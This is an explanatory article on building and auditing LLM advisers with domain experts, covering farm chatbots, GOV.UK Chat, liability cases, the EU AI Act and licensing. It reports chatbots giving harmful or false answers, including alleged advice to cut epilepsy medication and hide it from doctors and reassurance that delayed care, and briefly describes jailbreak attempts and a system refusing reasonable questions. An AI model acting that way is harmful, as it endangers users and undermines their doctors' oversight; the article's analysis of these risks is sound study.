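# Keeping domain experts in the loop when building and auditing large language model advisers

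## What the process is for and where the idea came from

An LLM adviser is a service that uses a large language model (LLM), the kind of software behind ChatGPT, to answer questions people would otherwise take to a professional such as an agronomist, a doctor or a lawyer. Several already exist for farmers. A bean grower in Kenya can call a number, ask in Swahili when to plant, and hear a reply. Malawi's government has put money into an app called Ulangizi, whose answers follow the agriculture ministry's official advice (Gondwe, 2025, *How AI is helping some small scale farmers weather a changing climate*).

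Most of the software developers who build these services are not agronomists or doctors, so they bring in domain experts, people with recognised training or practice in the field of the advice. This is usually called "human in the loop", which means that a person's judgement is a required step somewhere in building, releasing, checking or correcting the adviser. The term covers both an agronomist who reads every answer before a farmer hears it and one who approved a stack of manuals two years ago and has not looked at the service since. These arrangements protect the farmer to very different degrees, so the term means little unless it is clear which step requires the expert's judgement.

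### How the model produces an answer

During training, an LLM learns which words tend to appear together, and in what order, from an enormous amount of text. It answers a question piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of everything before it. This process doesn't check whether a pesticide is still on sale unless the developers connect the model to a source that lists pesticides. The prose is equally smooth whether the content is right or wrong, so a reader without expertise has very little basis for telling which it is.

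Most farm advisers therefore use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system looks up passages in a document collection chosen by the developers and gives them to the model to answer from. In *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers*, Collis, Kinyua and colleagues (2026) follow one question through such a system. They draw on five advisers built in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar under the AIEP initiative, which has Gates Foundation funding. The system converts the bean grower's spoken Swahili to text, and a translation model turns the text into English. The system classifies the question as one about beans that needs weather data, and requests a forecast. The model finds the planting calendar for beans in the document collection and writes a reply that fits the forecast. The reply is then translated into Swahili and converted to speech. She hears the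 answer 5 to 8 seconds after asking. Retrieval gives the builders more control over what the model works from, and it leaves a record that an expert can inspect later. Collis and colleagues still call it "not a full safety mechanism", because the system can fetch the wrong passage and the model can add things that no passage contains.

A weed scientist at the University of California asked ChatGPT which insecticides growers may use against armyworms in the state's water-seeded rice, and wrote up the result in UC Weed Science's *Be Wary of Relying on Chat GPT for Agricultural Questions*. ChatGPT listed six products, only one of which growers there use. The others were not used in California, were meant for different pests, or were no longer on the market. The list would have looked sensible to anyone who did not already know the answer. The test was informal and done in 2024 or earlier, and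 a couple of questions prove little about error rates.

A correct answer can also be useless to the person who asked. According to Collis and colleagues, the right advice often depends on what grew on the plot last season, how much fertiliser it has already received, which inputs the farmer can get and afford, and which government schemes she can use. Farmers mention very little of this in their questions. In a survey of more than 800 users of the AIEP advisers, half of those who had not acted on the advice gave money or unavailable inputs as the reason. This also makes exam results less reassuring. The 2024 perspective *Large language models can help boost food production* cites a test in which a model answered 93% of the questions from the US certification exam for crop advisers. But an exam question includes the relevant facts and has one right answer, and the agronomists who worked with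 the AIEP teams found it hard to write non-trivial farm questions like that.

Other errors happen before the model does anything. The AIEP speech and translation software turned one Hindi pronunciation of "mushroom" into "mosquitoes", so the search was for the wrong thing. Some spellings of the word for paddy rice became "money".

### The cassava test of 2023

The idea of building experts into the design process comes, at least in farming, from *Large language models and agricultural extension services* (Tzachor, Devare and colleagues, *Nature Food*, November 2023). Agricultural extension is the service, usually public, that sends trained agents to advise farmers. Most of the paper's eight authors came from CGIAR, a network of international farm research centres. They tried GPT, the model family behind ChatGPT, on technical advice for cassava growers in Nigeria to see whether it could put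 scientific findings into plain language and fit recommendations to a particular farmer's situation.

Accounts of what happened differ. According to *GPT's inaccuracies in agriculture could lead to crop losses and food crises* (2024), a press release from Tzachor's university, Reichman University in Israel, the team tried versions 3.5 and 4.0 of ChatGPT. Its pesticide advice for the fall armyworm, a maize pest, was ambiguous. For cassava, it recommended applying herbicides at the wrong time, which would have damaged the crop.

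Koo, Devare and King, three of the paper's other authors, give a milder account in *Can we trust AI to generate agricultural extension advisories?*, an article for the food policy institute IFPRI. They describe answers to a question about weeds in cassava. Some were too generic and didn't mention what to do at each stage of the crop's growth. Others called for materials that a smallholder might not be able to afford. The article describes the answers as "not technically inaccurate, but not particularly helpful".

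Both accounts may describe the same answers. If advice to spray leaves out the growth stage, one agronomist might call it incomplete and another might call it badly timed. This is a guess, though, and "wrong" is hard to reconcile with "not inaccurate". Later readers have mostly taken the harsher view. The UC Weed Science article describes problems ranging from vagueness to inaccuracy, and *Retrieval-grounded multilingual LLM assistance for island smallholder farmers*, a 2026 paper, cites the study as a warning against output that is confidently wrong and ignores context.

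The disagreement affects anyone designing checks. An agronomist with the herbicide label in front of her will catch a wrong spraying date. But she may well approve a technically sound recommendation that costs more than the farmer earns in a month, unless someone has asked her to judge affordability and she knows what people in that district can buy.

The remedy in the paper's abstract is an "idealized LLM design process with human experts in the loop", meant to make the spread of these tools across farming safe and responsible. Koo and colleagues add a little detail. They want AI experts to work with experts in small-scale farming, farm data and local knowledge to be in a form that others can find and reuse, design to start from what farmers need, and farmers and agents to have better digital skills. In the university's release, Tzachor emphasized the absence of safeguards more than the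 errors themselves: nobody oversaw how people used the models, evaluated whether they suited the setting, or answered for the consequences (the next section covers legal responsibility). None of these sources gives a numbered procedure. The steps in the following sections come from later projects that built and tested advisers, not from the 2023 paper.

The test result is now dated, since it concerns models from early 2023 that had no vetted document collection to draw on, and even at the time it was not the only evidence. In *Evaluating responses by ChatGPT to farmers' questions on irrigated lowland rice cultivation*, Ibrahim, Senthilkumar and Saito (2024) collected 32 questions from rice farmers in Kano State, also in Nigeria, and had ChatGPT and six randomly selected extension agents answer them. Four evaluators scored the answers for quality and local relevance, and ChatGPT scored higher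 than the agents. Agronomists in the AIEP project have since rated newer models very highly. The milder complaint by Koo and colleagues has held up better. When farmers in the AIEP survey said they would not recommend an adviser, the main reason was that the information was incomplete or not relevant to them. A better model helps with that only if it can find out the farmer's circumstances.

### Where an expert can step in

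"Experts in the loop" can refer to at least six different jobs, and a single project may use several. In *A human in the loop approach to applying large language models*, Mourtzinis, Silva and colleagues (2025) produced a management plan for soybean farms from published research. *Applying large language models for farm management insight*, from the UW–Madison Data Science Institute, reports that four models screened the studies, while experts settled the cases where the models disagreed and validated the results on a 20% sample. Experts also defined ten questions about farm management. Two of the models extracted answers from the studies, and experts reviewed those answers before the plan was written. The plan was a one-off document, whereas a live service needs the same kinds of judgement plus some way to hear from the people who used the advice.

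| What the experts do | What this can catch | What it cannot catch |
|---|---|---|
| Divide the work: decide which questions the model may answer and which go to a person | Topics where a mistake would do serious harm, before anyone asks about them | Bad answers on the topics the model may handle |
| Supply knowledge: choose and vet the documents | Outdated, missing or foreign recommendations | A wrong passage fetched, or a claim the model adds by itself |
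| Set standards: write criteria and model answers for testing | Weaknesses that recur across the test questions | Problems in questions that nobody thought to include |
| Check single answers before the user gets them | A visible mistake, before it does damage | Facts the user left out, and errors the reviewer waves through |
| Audit a sample of past answers | How often the adviser errs, and in what way | Harm already done, and rare errors outside the sample |
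| Handle complaints | Advice that people could not follow, or that failed in the field | Errors that users never notice or never report |

The gaps in the right-hand column differ in size. In the exchange where a mushroom became mosquitoes, an agronomist checking the English would see a reasonable reply to a question about mosquitoes and approve it. Someone who speaks Hindi and can listen to the recording would catch the error at once, and so would the farmer. In this case the complaint line works better than expert review, even though it looks like the weakest of the six jobs because it works only after the fact.

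It is also unclear how often a person checks every answer, which is the most protective arrangement. eTrade for all, a partnership on digital trade and development, claims that in most current deployments extension agents or agronomists examine the results before they reach farmers. This cannot be true of the Kenyan telephone service, which replies in 5 to 8 seconds, too fast for anyone to read the answer first. The claim fits better where an extension agent uses the service and passes the advice on to farmers, as Digital Green, a non-profit in the AIEP group, has done, though the agent may not check the answer before relaying it.

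### Too few experts to go round

LLM advisers exist largely because there are not enough experts, so having an expert read everything is not a practical solution to these problems. To show the scale of the shortage, nearly every work on the subject cites 570 million small farms, which is slightly off. FAO's *Small family farmers produce a third of the world's food* explains that 570 million was a 2014 estimate of all the world's farms, nine in ten of them family farms, and that the newer estimate is more than 608 million family farms. Most of the farms are under two hectares, so there are still far too many small farms for the available experts to advise.

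Collis and colleagues report fewer than one extension agent for every 750 farmers in India and for every 1,000 in Kenya. Both figures understate the shortage. India's recommended ratio is 1:750, and Nedumaran and Ravi (2019) found in *Agriculture Extension System in India* that actual staffing falls short of it. Meera and Sulaiman, in *Public Agricultural Extension under Strain and Its Hidden Opportunity Cost*, report that the state agriculture departments have filled only 91,288 of their 143,863 posts. India has 146.5 million farm holdings, so that is about 1,600 holdings for each person in post, and filling every vacancy would still leave about 1,000. They also cite a much worse figure in current discussion, fewer than one worker per 5,000 farmers. These workers also spend much of their time on subsidy paperwork and data entry.

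Kenya's figures vary even more, depending on the source and the area. In its *Kenya Agricultural Sector Extension Policy* (2023), the Ministry of Agriculture and Livestock Development conceded that the ratio had not improved and restated a target of one agent per 600 farmers by 2029. Kanyadudi's newspaper opinion piece, *Invest in agriculture extension services for overall growth* (2024), gives one agent per 1,093 farm households. AFAAS's *Strengthening AEAS Delivery in Muranga County* (2024) gives a ratio of one to 7,950 in Murang'a County.

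The service these agents provide also has problems. IFPRI's *Grounding AI in practice* lists conflicting messages from rival providers, advice tied to the sale of inputs, and farmers rarely having a say in evaluating the service. So a language model adviser that is sometimes wrong might still be better than what many farmers have now, which is often no advice at all.

By a rough estimate, experts would not have time to check every answer. Suppose each of 1,000 farmers sends one question a week and an agronomist needs two minutes to check each answer. Checking them all would take her about 33 hours, close to her whole working week, and leave little time for farm visits. At the same rates, every agent in Murang'a would need 265 hours a week. Digital Green has drawn on more than 2.2 million farmer queries to build its test questions. At two minutes each, one person working full time would need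 about forty years to check the answers to those queries.

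## Deciding what the model may answer and who is responsible

Experts cannot read every answer, so a team has to choose which questions go to them. It should choose before it builds anything, since both the software and the staffing depend on that choice. For example, an adviser that passes questions about chest pain to a nurse needs a nurse on duty and a quick way to reach that nurse.

The team starts with a few hundred real questions from call-centre logs, extension officers' notes or a small pilot. Domain experts group the questions and rate each group on how much harm a wrong answer would do and on how far the right answer depends on facts the model does not have.

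To rate harm, the experts can picture a person who follows the wrong answer exactly, and ask what she loses and whether she can get it back. For example, sending a form to the wrong office delays her by a few weeks, but spraying a herbicide at the wrong time can destroy her crop.

Missing facts are harder to spot. Public Sector Network's *AI is exposing the organisation* points out that an answer can state a general rule correctly but leave out the exception, threshold or personal circumstance that changes what the rule means. Such an answer can be clear and based on an official source but still be unsafe to act on.

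One way to find the missing facts is to listen to what experts ask before they advise. In March 2025 IFPRI held focus groups with about 30 field extension officers from seven African countries to learn how they work out what a farmer needs when they know little about her. The officers kept asking, listening and adjusting until they understood the problem, including parts the farmer had not put into words. If officers always ask about three things before they recommend a spray, the model lacks those three facts. In *'Active listening' for chat interfaces*, the UK's Government Digital Service looked at 200 real question-answer pairs and found at least eight ways a chatbot could help more by working out the person's needs before answering.

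The two ratings together point to one of four arrangements:

| | The right answer is much the same for everyone | The right answer depends on facts about the user |
|---|---|---|
| A mistake is cheap or easy to undo | The model answers alone | The model answers, and experts audit a sample |
| A mistake could do serious harm | An expert approves the answer first | An expert answers, and the model only assists |

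Expert approval works best when the answer is the same for everyone, because the reviewer has what she needs to judge it, such as the pesticide label or the benefit rules. When the answer depends on the user, she has only the same incomplete question the model was given, so approving a draft adds little and she has to talk to the person. Audits are suited to catching less serious failures to account for the user's situation, because one such answer often looks fine and the pattern only appears across many. Even where the model answers without expert approval, experts have vetted the documents and tested the system beforehand.

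### Six questions, sorted

The Government Digital Service (GDS) uses the two benefits questions below to illustrate its chatbot in *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) and *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026). Researchers asked ChatGPT the two farm questions in the tests on Californian rice and Nigerian cassava. The health questions paraphrase what two people asked ChatGPT, according to lawsuits filed in 2026.

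| Question | If the answer is wrong | Facts the model lacks | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| How can I apply for free childcare? | A delay or a wasted application | Few, since the procedure is published | The model answers alone |
| I have just had a baby, how can the government help me? | The parent misses money she could have claimed | Her job, income and household | The model answers, and experts audit a sample |
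| Which insecticides may growers use against armyworms in California's water-seeded rice? | A useless or unlawful spray | Few, since the list is the same for every grower in the state | An expert approves first |
| How do I control the weeds in my cassava? | Damage to the crop, or money the farmer doesn't have | Growth stage, budget, what local shops stock | Split between the model and an extension officer |
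| What is causing my dizzy spells? | The patient misses an emergency | Medical history, an examination, tests | A doctor answers |
| Can I cut down my epilepsy medicine? | Seizures, possibly death | Dose, seizure history, other drugs | A doctor answers |

An expert can approve one answer to the insecticide question and let the model reuse it until the list of permitted products changes, which takes only a few hours a year. The approved answer needs an expiry date, or the model will end up giving an outdated list like the one ChatGPT gave the weed scientist.

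The cassava question spans more than one category. The model can advise on hand weeding, with experts auditing a sample of its answers, because bad advice there does little damage. Questions about which herbicide to use and when should go to an extension officer. But officers are so scarce that one may not reply before weeds overrun the crop, and meanwhile the farmer may buy whatever the shop recommends. Teams should therefore rate the harm of giving no answer as well as the harm of giving a wrong one.

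A less demanding compromise works for cassava. The model prompts the farmer for the age of the plants and how much they can spend, then picks from a set of answers that an agronomist approved for each case. Once the farmer has supplied these facts, the model can treat the question like the insecticide one. This doesn't work for dizzy spells, because the patient can't report the result of an examination that nobody has done.

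In the dizziness case, Entrepreneur's *A Florida Pastor Is Suing OpenAI* reports that ChatGPT stopped recommending a doctor over time and told Scott Winters his symptoms were "not something dangerous". He went into hospital in July 2025 with a life-threatening blood clot in the lung. Business Standard's *When AI chatbots become advisors, who is responsible when things go wrong?* reports that the parents of Bowen Wan, who died in February 2026, allege that ChatGPT encouraged her to reduce her epilepsy medication and hide the plan from her doctors. These are allegations, and OpenAI says the Wan case involved an older version. In both accounts, though, the harm built up over a long series of messages, so a system that checks only the first message for danger would miss it. In this arrangement, the model is limited to tasks such as turning a symptom diary into a page for the doctor and telling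 the user when not to wait for an appointment.

### How GOV.UK Chat enforces the boundary

Once a team has sorted the questions, the software has to recognise which kind a user is asking. GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot in the British government's app, is a well-documented attempt at this. It answers from guidance published on GOV.UK and tries to separate questions the guidance can answer from requests for advice.

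GDS describes how GOV.UK Chat works in *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), in *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, and in an official transparency record, *DSIT*. The system first scans the user's message for email addresses, phone numbers and card numbers, and rejects the message if it finds any. A separate call to the language model checks for a "jailbreak", meaning wording meant to trick the system into an answer it should not give. The model then classifies what the user wants and picks from a fixed set of responses. It returns a greeting, and it responds to a request for advice by suggesting where to go next. For a question such as "How do I apply for a UTR?", which is about a tax reference number, the system searches about 100,000 pages and the model writes an answer from what it finds. Before the user sees the answer, another call checks the draft against a numbered list of rules, and the system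 withholds any draft that breaks one. This check also looks for advice that has slipped through.

The boundary is unclear even in the government's own descriptions. According to Think Digital Partners' *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* (2026), officials said at the launch in May that GDS had not designed the tool to give personalised advice, but in the transparency record GDS promises "quick, personalised answers". Both can be true if the tool selects the guidance that fits a person without telling her what to do, though the new parent is unlikely to notice the difference.

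Examples are more useful here than definitions. GDS keeps a test set of user questions, each paired with its correct label, and measures the classifier by precision and recall. For the "advice" label, precision is the share of questions given that label that were requests for advice, and recall is the share of all requests for advice that the classifier caught. A cautious team sets the system to favour recall and accepts that it will turn away some ordinary questions. GDS does not publish the scores in the record, so outsiders can't tell how often GOV.UK Chat mislabels questions.

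Some misrouting is predictable. "What is the usual dose?" sounds like a request for information, but the person asking may be about to take the drug. A single message may contain two questions that belong in different arrangements. Speech recognition can also change the subject before the question reaches the classifier, as when it turned a farmer's question about mushrooms into one about mosquitoes. An expert will miss these errors if she reads only the questions the system refused, so she also has to read a sample of those it answered.

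A system can also refuse too much. In the web pilot, the Government Digital Service (GDS) found that some people phrased reasonable questions in ways the system couldn't answer with confidence, and some got no answer. GDS added clarifying questions, and the system gives partial answers when the guidance covers only part of the question. It now answers 88% of the questions within its scope. GDS thinks no answer is better than a misleading one. That is true if the user then calls the right office, but a user who turns to a general chatbot may be worse off, since GDS reports that such chatbots score lower on questions about government.

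When the system does answer, GDS rates 90% of its answers as accurate, up from 76% at the first benchmark. Assessors pass an answer only if it meets all the standards of published content, and many of the answers that fail still get part of the question right. But a partial answer about a benefit can leave out the condition that disqualifies the reader.

Users also reword their questions. GDS counted 508 jailbreak attempts in two pilots with about 26,000 questions, and says its safeguards stopped them all. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tested the system, and a separate security check both found it resilient but warned that nobody can guarantee this. Deliberate attacks are also easier to recognise than innocent rewording. Someone who asks "should I stop taking these?", gets a refusal, and then tries "what happens when people stop taking these?" just wants an answer. A classifier that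 reads the whole conversation is more likely to detect that the question hasn't changed.

GOV.UK Chat lacks the last piece, a person to pass the question to. Some pilot users wanted an adviser who could see their records. GDS says it is working on a handover to departments' support staff within the same interface, but the tool did not offer one when GDS reported on the pilots in March 2026. So GOV.UK Chat can support only the two arrangements in the top row of the grid. For anything below that row, it can tell people where to go, but they have to start again there.

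### Who decides, who can stop it and who answers for harm

One of Tzachor's complaints about the early farm chatbots was that nobody was responsible for the consequences. The solution is to record, before launch, who is responsible. The table below gives a sensible default. "Developer" covers both the company that builds the software and the company that supplies the model, since these are often different.

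| Who | What they decide | Power to stop the service | What they answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | How the software sorts questions, which model version runs | Can switch off the software or withdraw the model | Defects in the software or model, and known weaknesses it failed to disclose |
| Deploying organisation | Whether to launch, what the model may answer, how much expert time to pay for | Full power, held by one named person | Harm to users in the first instance, even if it later recovers the money from the developer |
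| Content owner | What the documents advise and when they expire | Can withdraw a document and suspend the answers that depend on it | Wrong or outdated guidance |
| Reviewing expert | Whether a particular answer goes out | Can hold any answer and suspend a topic after a severe error | Approving an error that she had a fair chance to catch |
| User | Whether to act on the answer | Can only stop using it | Her own choices after a clear warning, but not errors she had no means of spotting |

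The deploying organisation bears the most responsibility because it makes the decisions that constrain the other parties. It chose to offer the service, and it decides which topics the model may cover and how much time the agronomist gets.

Part of this table is clear for GOV.UK Chat. Its senior responsible owner is the Director of Products and Services at the Government Digital Service (GDS). Anthropic supplies the model and gave engineering advice, without access to the data. Subject experts from several departments help to assess the answers. But under the heading "Human review", GDS describes only the user, who sees links to the source pages and is encouraged to check them. The terms of use, in *GOV.UK Chat* (2025), state this more directly: "You are responsible for checking the accuracy of GOV.UK Chat's answers."

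This works for a fee or a deadline, which anyone can check by following the link, but it works badly for omissions, because the relevant exception may be on a page the system never found. Many people also use the chatbot because they found the guidance hard to follow.

GDS also states in the record that the tool neither makes nor assists decisions, so the record describes no appeal process. GDS presumably means official decisions. People in its pilots said the answers helped them decide what to do next. If a mother doesn't claim a benefit because the chatbot told her she wouldn't qualify, she has no official decision to appeal.

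### The moral crumple zone

Naming a reviewer makes the service look safer, but it also provides a convenient person to blame if something goes wrong, a drawback the table doesn't show. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) gave this problem its name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest human may absorb the blame even though she had little control over what the system did, and this protects the technology's reputation.

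One of Elish's main examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where a valve stuck open. The control room had no direct reading of the cooling water in the steam generator tank, so the operators relied on another, misleading gauge and shut off the emergency pumps. Headlines blamed human error, but managers had known for weeks about the filter trouble that started the chain of events and had kept the reactor running.

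Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot had handed control to pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring it. The pilots then stalled the plane. News reports focused on their confusion and mentioned further down that Airbus already knew about the icing fault and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft.

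Elish also describes a case in which the manufacturer took the blame rather than the operators. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses. The technicians had no way of seeing the fault, and investigators had traced it to the software before the story became public. Elish concludes that operators are most exposed to blame when an accident is sudden and public, and when they appear to have had a chance to prevent it. She limits her argument to public perceptions of blame, mainly in America, and leaves legal liability aside.

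On this view, an agronomist who approves answers for a farm adviser is very exposed to blame. At two minutes per answer, she reviews 240 in an eight-hour day. She may see only an English translation and never hear the farmer's voice. If she rejects too many answers, the queue grows and her manager notices. If a crop dies, the log shows that a qualified agronomist approved the advice.

The objection is a good one, but reviewers can still be responsible for some mistakes. A doctor who signs a prescription without reading it has done something wrong. Elish herself thinks it reasonable to hold people accountable, and accepts that automation has made flying much safer. She criticises the gap between the control people have and the responsibility they bear. A deploying organisation can close most of that gap by ensuring that the reviewer has time, information, competence and the power to refuse.

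Reviewers need enough time for the hard questions. The organisation can time them on test answers to find out how much they need, and then cap the number each person handles in a day. Reviewers also need the user's original words, or the recording if she spoke, along with the passages the model worked from and anything it asked her. A reviewer who has only the final text has to guess what the user asked, much as the operators at Three Mile Island had to guess the water level.

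A competent reviewer needs to know the place as well as the subject, since a maize specialist from another region may not know what the local shops sell. She also needs practice to stay competent. Elish cites research showing that skills decline when automation takes over, and suggests this as one reason the Air France pilots failed at a recovery that should have been simple. A reviewer who only approves drafts may lose her skills too, so she should answer some questions from scratch.

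A reviewer needs to be able to reject an answer without it counting against her, and to suspend a topic if the same error keeps coming back. She also needs something else to offer the farmer, because if the only alternative to a doubtful answer is no answer, she will feel pressure to approve it.

If one of these conditions is missing, the organisation should be responsible for the error and should put this in the reviewer's contract. If all of them are met, the reviewer is responsible only for the mistakes she could reasonably have seen, because reviewers miss errors even in good conditions. Making users responsible for accuracy fails the same test, because a GOV.UK Chat user has plenty of time and can ignore the answer but usually lacks the knowledge to judge it.

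### What courts have decided

The best-known ruling supports placing responsibility first on the deploying organisation. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. It wrongly told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) recounts that the airline argued the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission" and awarded Moffatt 812.02 Canadian dollars.

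*Moffatt v. Air Canada* was a small claim, and it doesn't bind courts elsewhere. Legal 500's *Deploying Chatbots, Don't Overlook The Legal Risks* (2026) says an English court would probably reason similarly, because the tribunal used ordinary principles and asked whether the airline had taken reasonable care over accuracy. The article also lists unsettled questions, including how much oversight is reasonable, how often a company should test its chatbot, which warnings work, and who pays when an outside supplier provides the model.

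A Chinese court reached the opposite result on different facts. A user asked a general chatbot about university admissions and got a wrong campus address. The chatbot then promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and he sued. The Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed his claim in January 2026. According to Mondaq's *Hangzhou "AI Hallucination" Case*, the court held that a chatbot's promise does not bind its provider, and that an error alone does not create liability. The provider must take reasonable technical measures and warn users clearly that answers may be wrong, with stronger warnings on health and legal matters.

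Both rulings depended on the care the company took, so they conflict less than they appear to. Air Canada was also giving information about its own fares, which it could easily have checked, while the Chinese provider's general chatbot was describing someone else's campus. A farm adviser that passes on a ministry's official recommendations is closer to the Air Canada case.

Neither case involved the kind of advice that people usually get from a professional, but several pending ones do. Winters is suing OpenAI for negligence and the "unauthorized practice of medicine", reportedly the first claim that a chatbot's health advice directly harmed a person who sought medical guidance. Wan's parents sued in October 2026. Mondaq's *Generative AI Not Immune From Potential Legal Action* describes a case in Chicago in which an insurer wants more than $10 million from OpenAI. The insurer alleges that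 ChatGPT practised law without authorisation by persuading a user to try to reopen a settled claim and helping to prepare the court papers. Robinson & Cole's *When an AI Chatbot's Reassurance Becomes a Risk* cautions that the Wan allegations are unproven and that a bad outcome alone doesn't establish liability. The law firm adds that a disclaimer doesn't settle every question about a product's design.

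In *AI Companies Should be Liable for the Illegal Conduct of AI Chatbots*, MacCarthy (2025) proposes that the law should hold a company liable for a chatbot's advice whenever a human who gave the same advice would be liable. This rule would suit professional advice well, because courts already know what they expect of a doctor or a lawyer.

### Which advisers the EU treats as high-risk

The European Union's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, including human oversight. Article 14 requires providers to design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. These people must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it contradicts what one knows. Article 26 requires organisations that use the system to assign oversight to people with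 the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. These requirements are close to the conditions for a fair reviewing job, but neither article sets a minimum time per case.

Most LLM advisers probably fall outside this class. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describes two ways a system can enter it. The system may be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an independent assessment. This may apply to some diagnostic software. Or the system may have a use listed in the Act's Annex III, which does not list general farm advice.

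The high-risk list covers benefits and emergency care, but only for certain tasks. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight*, which summarises the draft, a system is high-risk if it analyses whether someone is eligible for unemployment benefit and recommends an outcome to the case handler, or if it ranks emergency department patients by priority. A chatbot that only gives a case handler existing facts, without evaluating them for eligibility, can be exempt.

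It is less clear whether tools that advise citizens directly count as high risk. In the employment part of its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), the Commission leaves out of the high-risk category software that helps a job applicant improve her CV, because she controls the software and only she sees the result. A benefits chatbot also shows its answers only to the person asking, but the authority that pays the benefit may be running it. That makes the comparison weaker, especially if the chatbot tells people they don't qualify.

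In the same draft, the Commission treats a system as making decisions about employment terms even if a person formally makes them, provided that person relies significantly on the system's output. Adding a nominal reviewer would therefore not take such a system out of the class. Refusals may have more effect. According to European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked*, the draft excludes general-purpose systems with sufficient safeguards against influencing elections, and one of its examples is a chatbot that clearly declines.

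None of these duties applies yet, because the EU postponed them in an amending law, the AI Omnibus. The law took effect on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the original deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. McCann FitzGerald adds that Annex III systems already in use by December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Public authorities must bring theirs into compliance by 2 August 2030. A benefits office could therefore run an eligibility tool for nearly four more years before the Act's oversight rules apply to it.

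### Advice that requires a licence

American states have addressed the problem through professional licensing. Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025. Licensed therapists there may still use AI for supporting work, but they must review and approve any treatment recommendations it produces, which in effect writes one of the four arrangements into law. MacCarthy noted soon afterwards that it was unclear whether the ban applied directly to companies like Meta, or only to businesses that use chatbots to offer therapy. Texas took a different approach, also in August 2025, when its attorney general began investigating Meta and Character.AI for allegedly presenting chatbots as therapeutic tools without medical credentials. *The Psychiatrist's Preview of Legal Cases Against Big AI* (Frances, 2026) reports that by April 2026 legislators had introduced or passed further measures to stop chatbots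 from acting as psychotherapists.

A team that builds on a commercial model also has to follow the supplier's rules, and OpenAI has changed its rules. An earlier version banned tailored legal, medical or financial advice "without review by a qualified professional". A developer quoted that version in *API usage policy*, on OpenAI's forum, when he asked whether he could charge for an app that played an "expert longevity doctor". In October 2025 OpenAI changed the requirement from review to "appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". The law firm Baker Donelson points out in *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* that OpenAI's tools kept answering such questions as before, and it reads the change as an attempt to limit liability.

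The version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) effective from 20 November 2026 applies the clause to people who build or offer tools that give others tailored advice requiring a licence. They must still involve a licensed professional appropriately, and they may not imply that the AI itself holds credentials. The longevity doctor would struggle to meet either requirement. The policy also bans automating high-stakes actions without human review in areas such as medicine, law and essential government services.

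OpenAI does not define "appropriate involvement". A doctor who approves each answer would presumably satisfy it, but one who audits fifty answers a month might not. The clause also depends on which kinds of advice require a licence under local law. California licenses the people who recommend pesticides to growers, so a service that answers the armyworm question there may need a licensed adviser. The same service would not need one in a place without such a licence.

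## Recruiting experts and building their knowledge into the adviser

Once a team has sorted its questions, it can work out whom to recruit. A team building an adviser that recommends insecticides in California needs someone who knows which products growers there are allowed to use. If the advice also has to fit a farmer's budget, the team will usually need a second person who knows what the local shops charge.

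FarmerChat, the adviser that Digital Green built under the AIEP initiative, has a sensible mix of reviewers in the Indian state of Bihar. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (Singh, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026) describes four reviewers with five to ten years' experience. Between them, they have backgrounds in government extension, non-profit agronomy and training lead farmers, and they work in both Hindi and English. Collis and colleagues found that native speakers on the team greatly sped up work in languages with little digital text. They also recommend an experienced product team to coordinate the agronomists and engineers.

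None of these projects explains how it chose the number of experts, but Digital Green's record of disagreements offers some guidance. Its reviewers agreed more than 90% of the time on quantities such as doses. They agreed less often on practices, such as whether to use organic or chemical methods, because good practice differs by region. So one competent reviewer may be enough for a dose if a colleague checks a sample. For questions of practice, a team needs at least two people from different backgrounds and someone senior to settle disputes. When both answers are sound, Digital Green keeps both.

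Busy professionals also need a reason to take part. To recruit doctors at a Brussels hospital for *Physician in the Loop Design of Interactive Agents*, Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues sent department heads a two-page introduction to generative AI. The first two heads they contacted, in oncology and geriatrics, agreed, and each brought about ten doctors. The developers stopped at two departments to keep the work focused and avoid disputes between specialties.

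Each group then had an interactive session of about an hour. The doctors suggested wording for a medical question and saw how the model's answers changed. The developers asked the model how to take blood from an artery for a blood gas analysis. It left out Allen's test, a safety check on the blood supply to the hand, and wrongly suggested a tourniquet. The doctors then watched the model answer using retrieved medical texts, and over the next few days they listed uses they wanted and sources they trusted. Griot and colleagues conclude that an hour is enough for doctors to propose relevant and feasible ideas. That is believable, but proposing ideas is easier than judging answers, and the researchers had looked for curious volunteers.

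Some of the knowledge an adviser needs comes from people without professional titles. The adviser in *Retrieval-grounded multilingual LLM assistance for island smallholder farmers* serves the Greek island of Kythera, and its records include traditional practices, a calendar of local crops and a glossary of dialect words. *AgriLLM*, from the CGIAR research network, reports that CGIAR held two workshops in Nairobi to collect questions and answers that reflect the concerns and language of farmers and extension agents as well as researchers. Farmers can supply the words people use and say which advice they could afford to follow. An agronomist should still check traditional practices before the adviser recommends them, because some harm the crop.

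### Twelve weeks with a chatbot team

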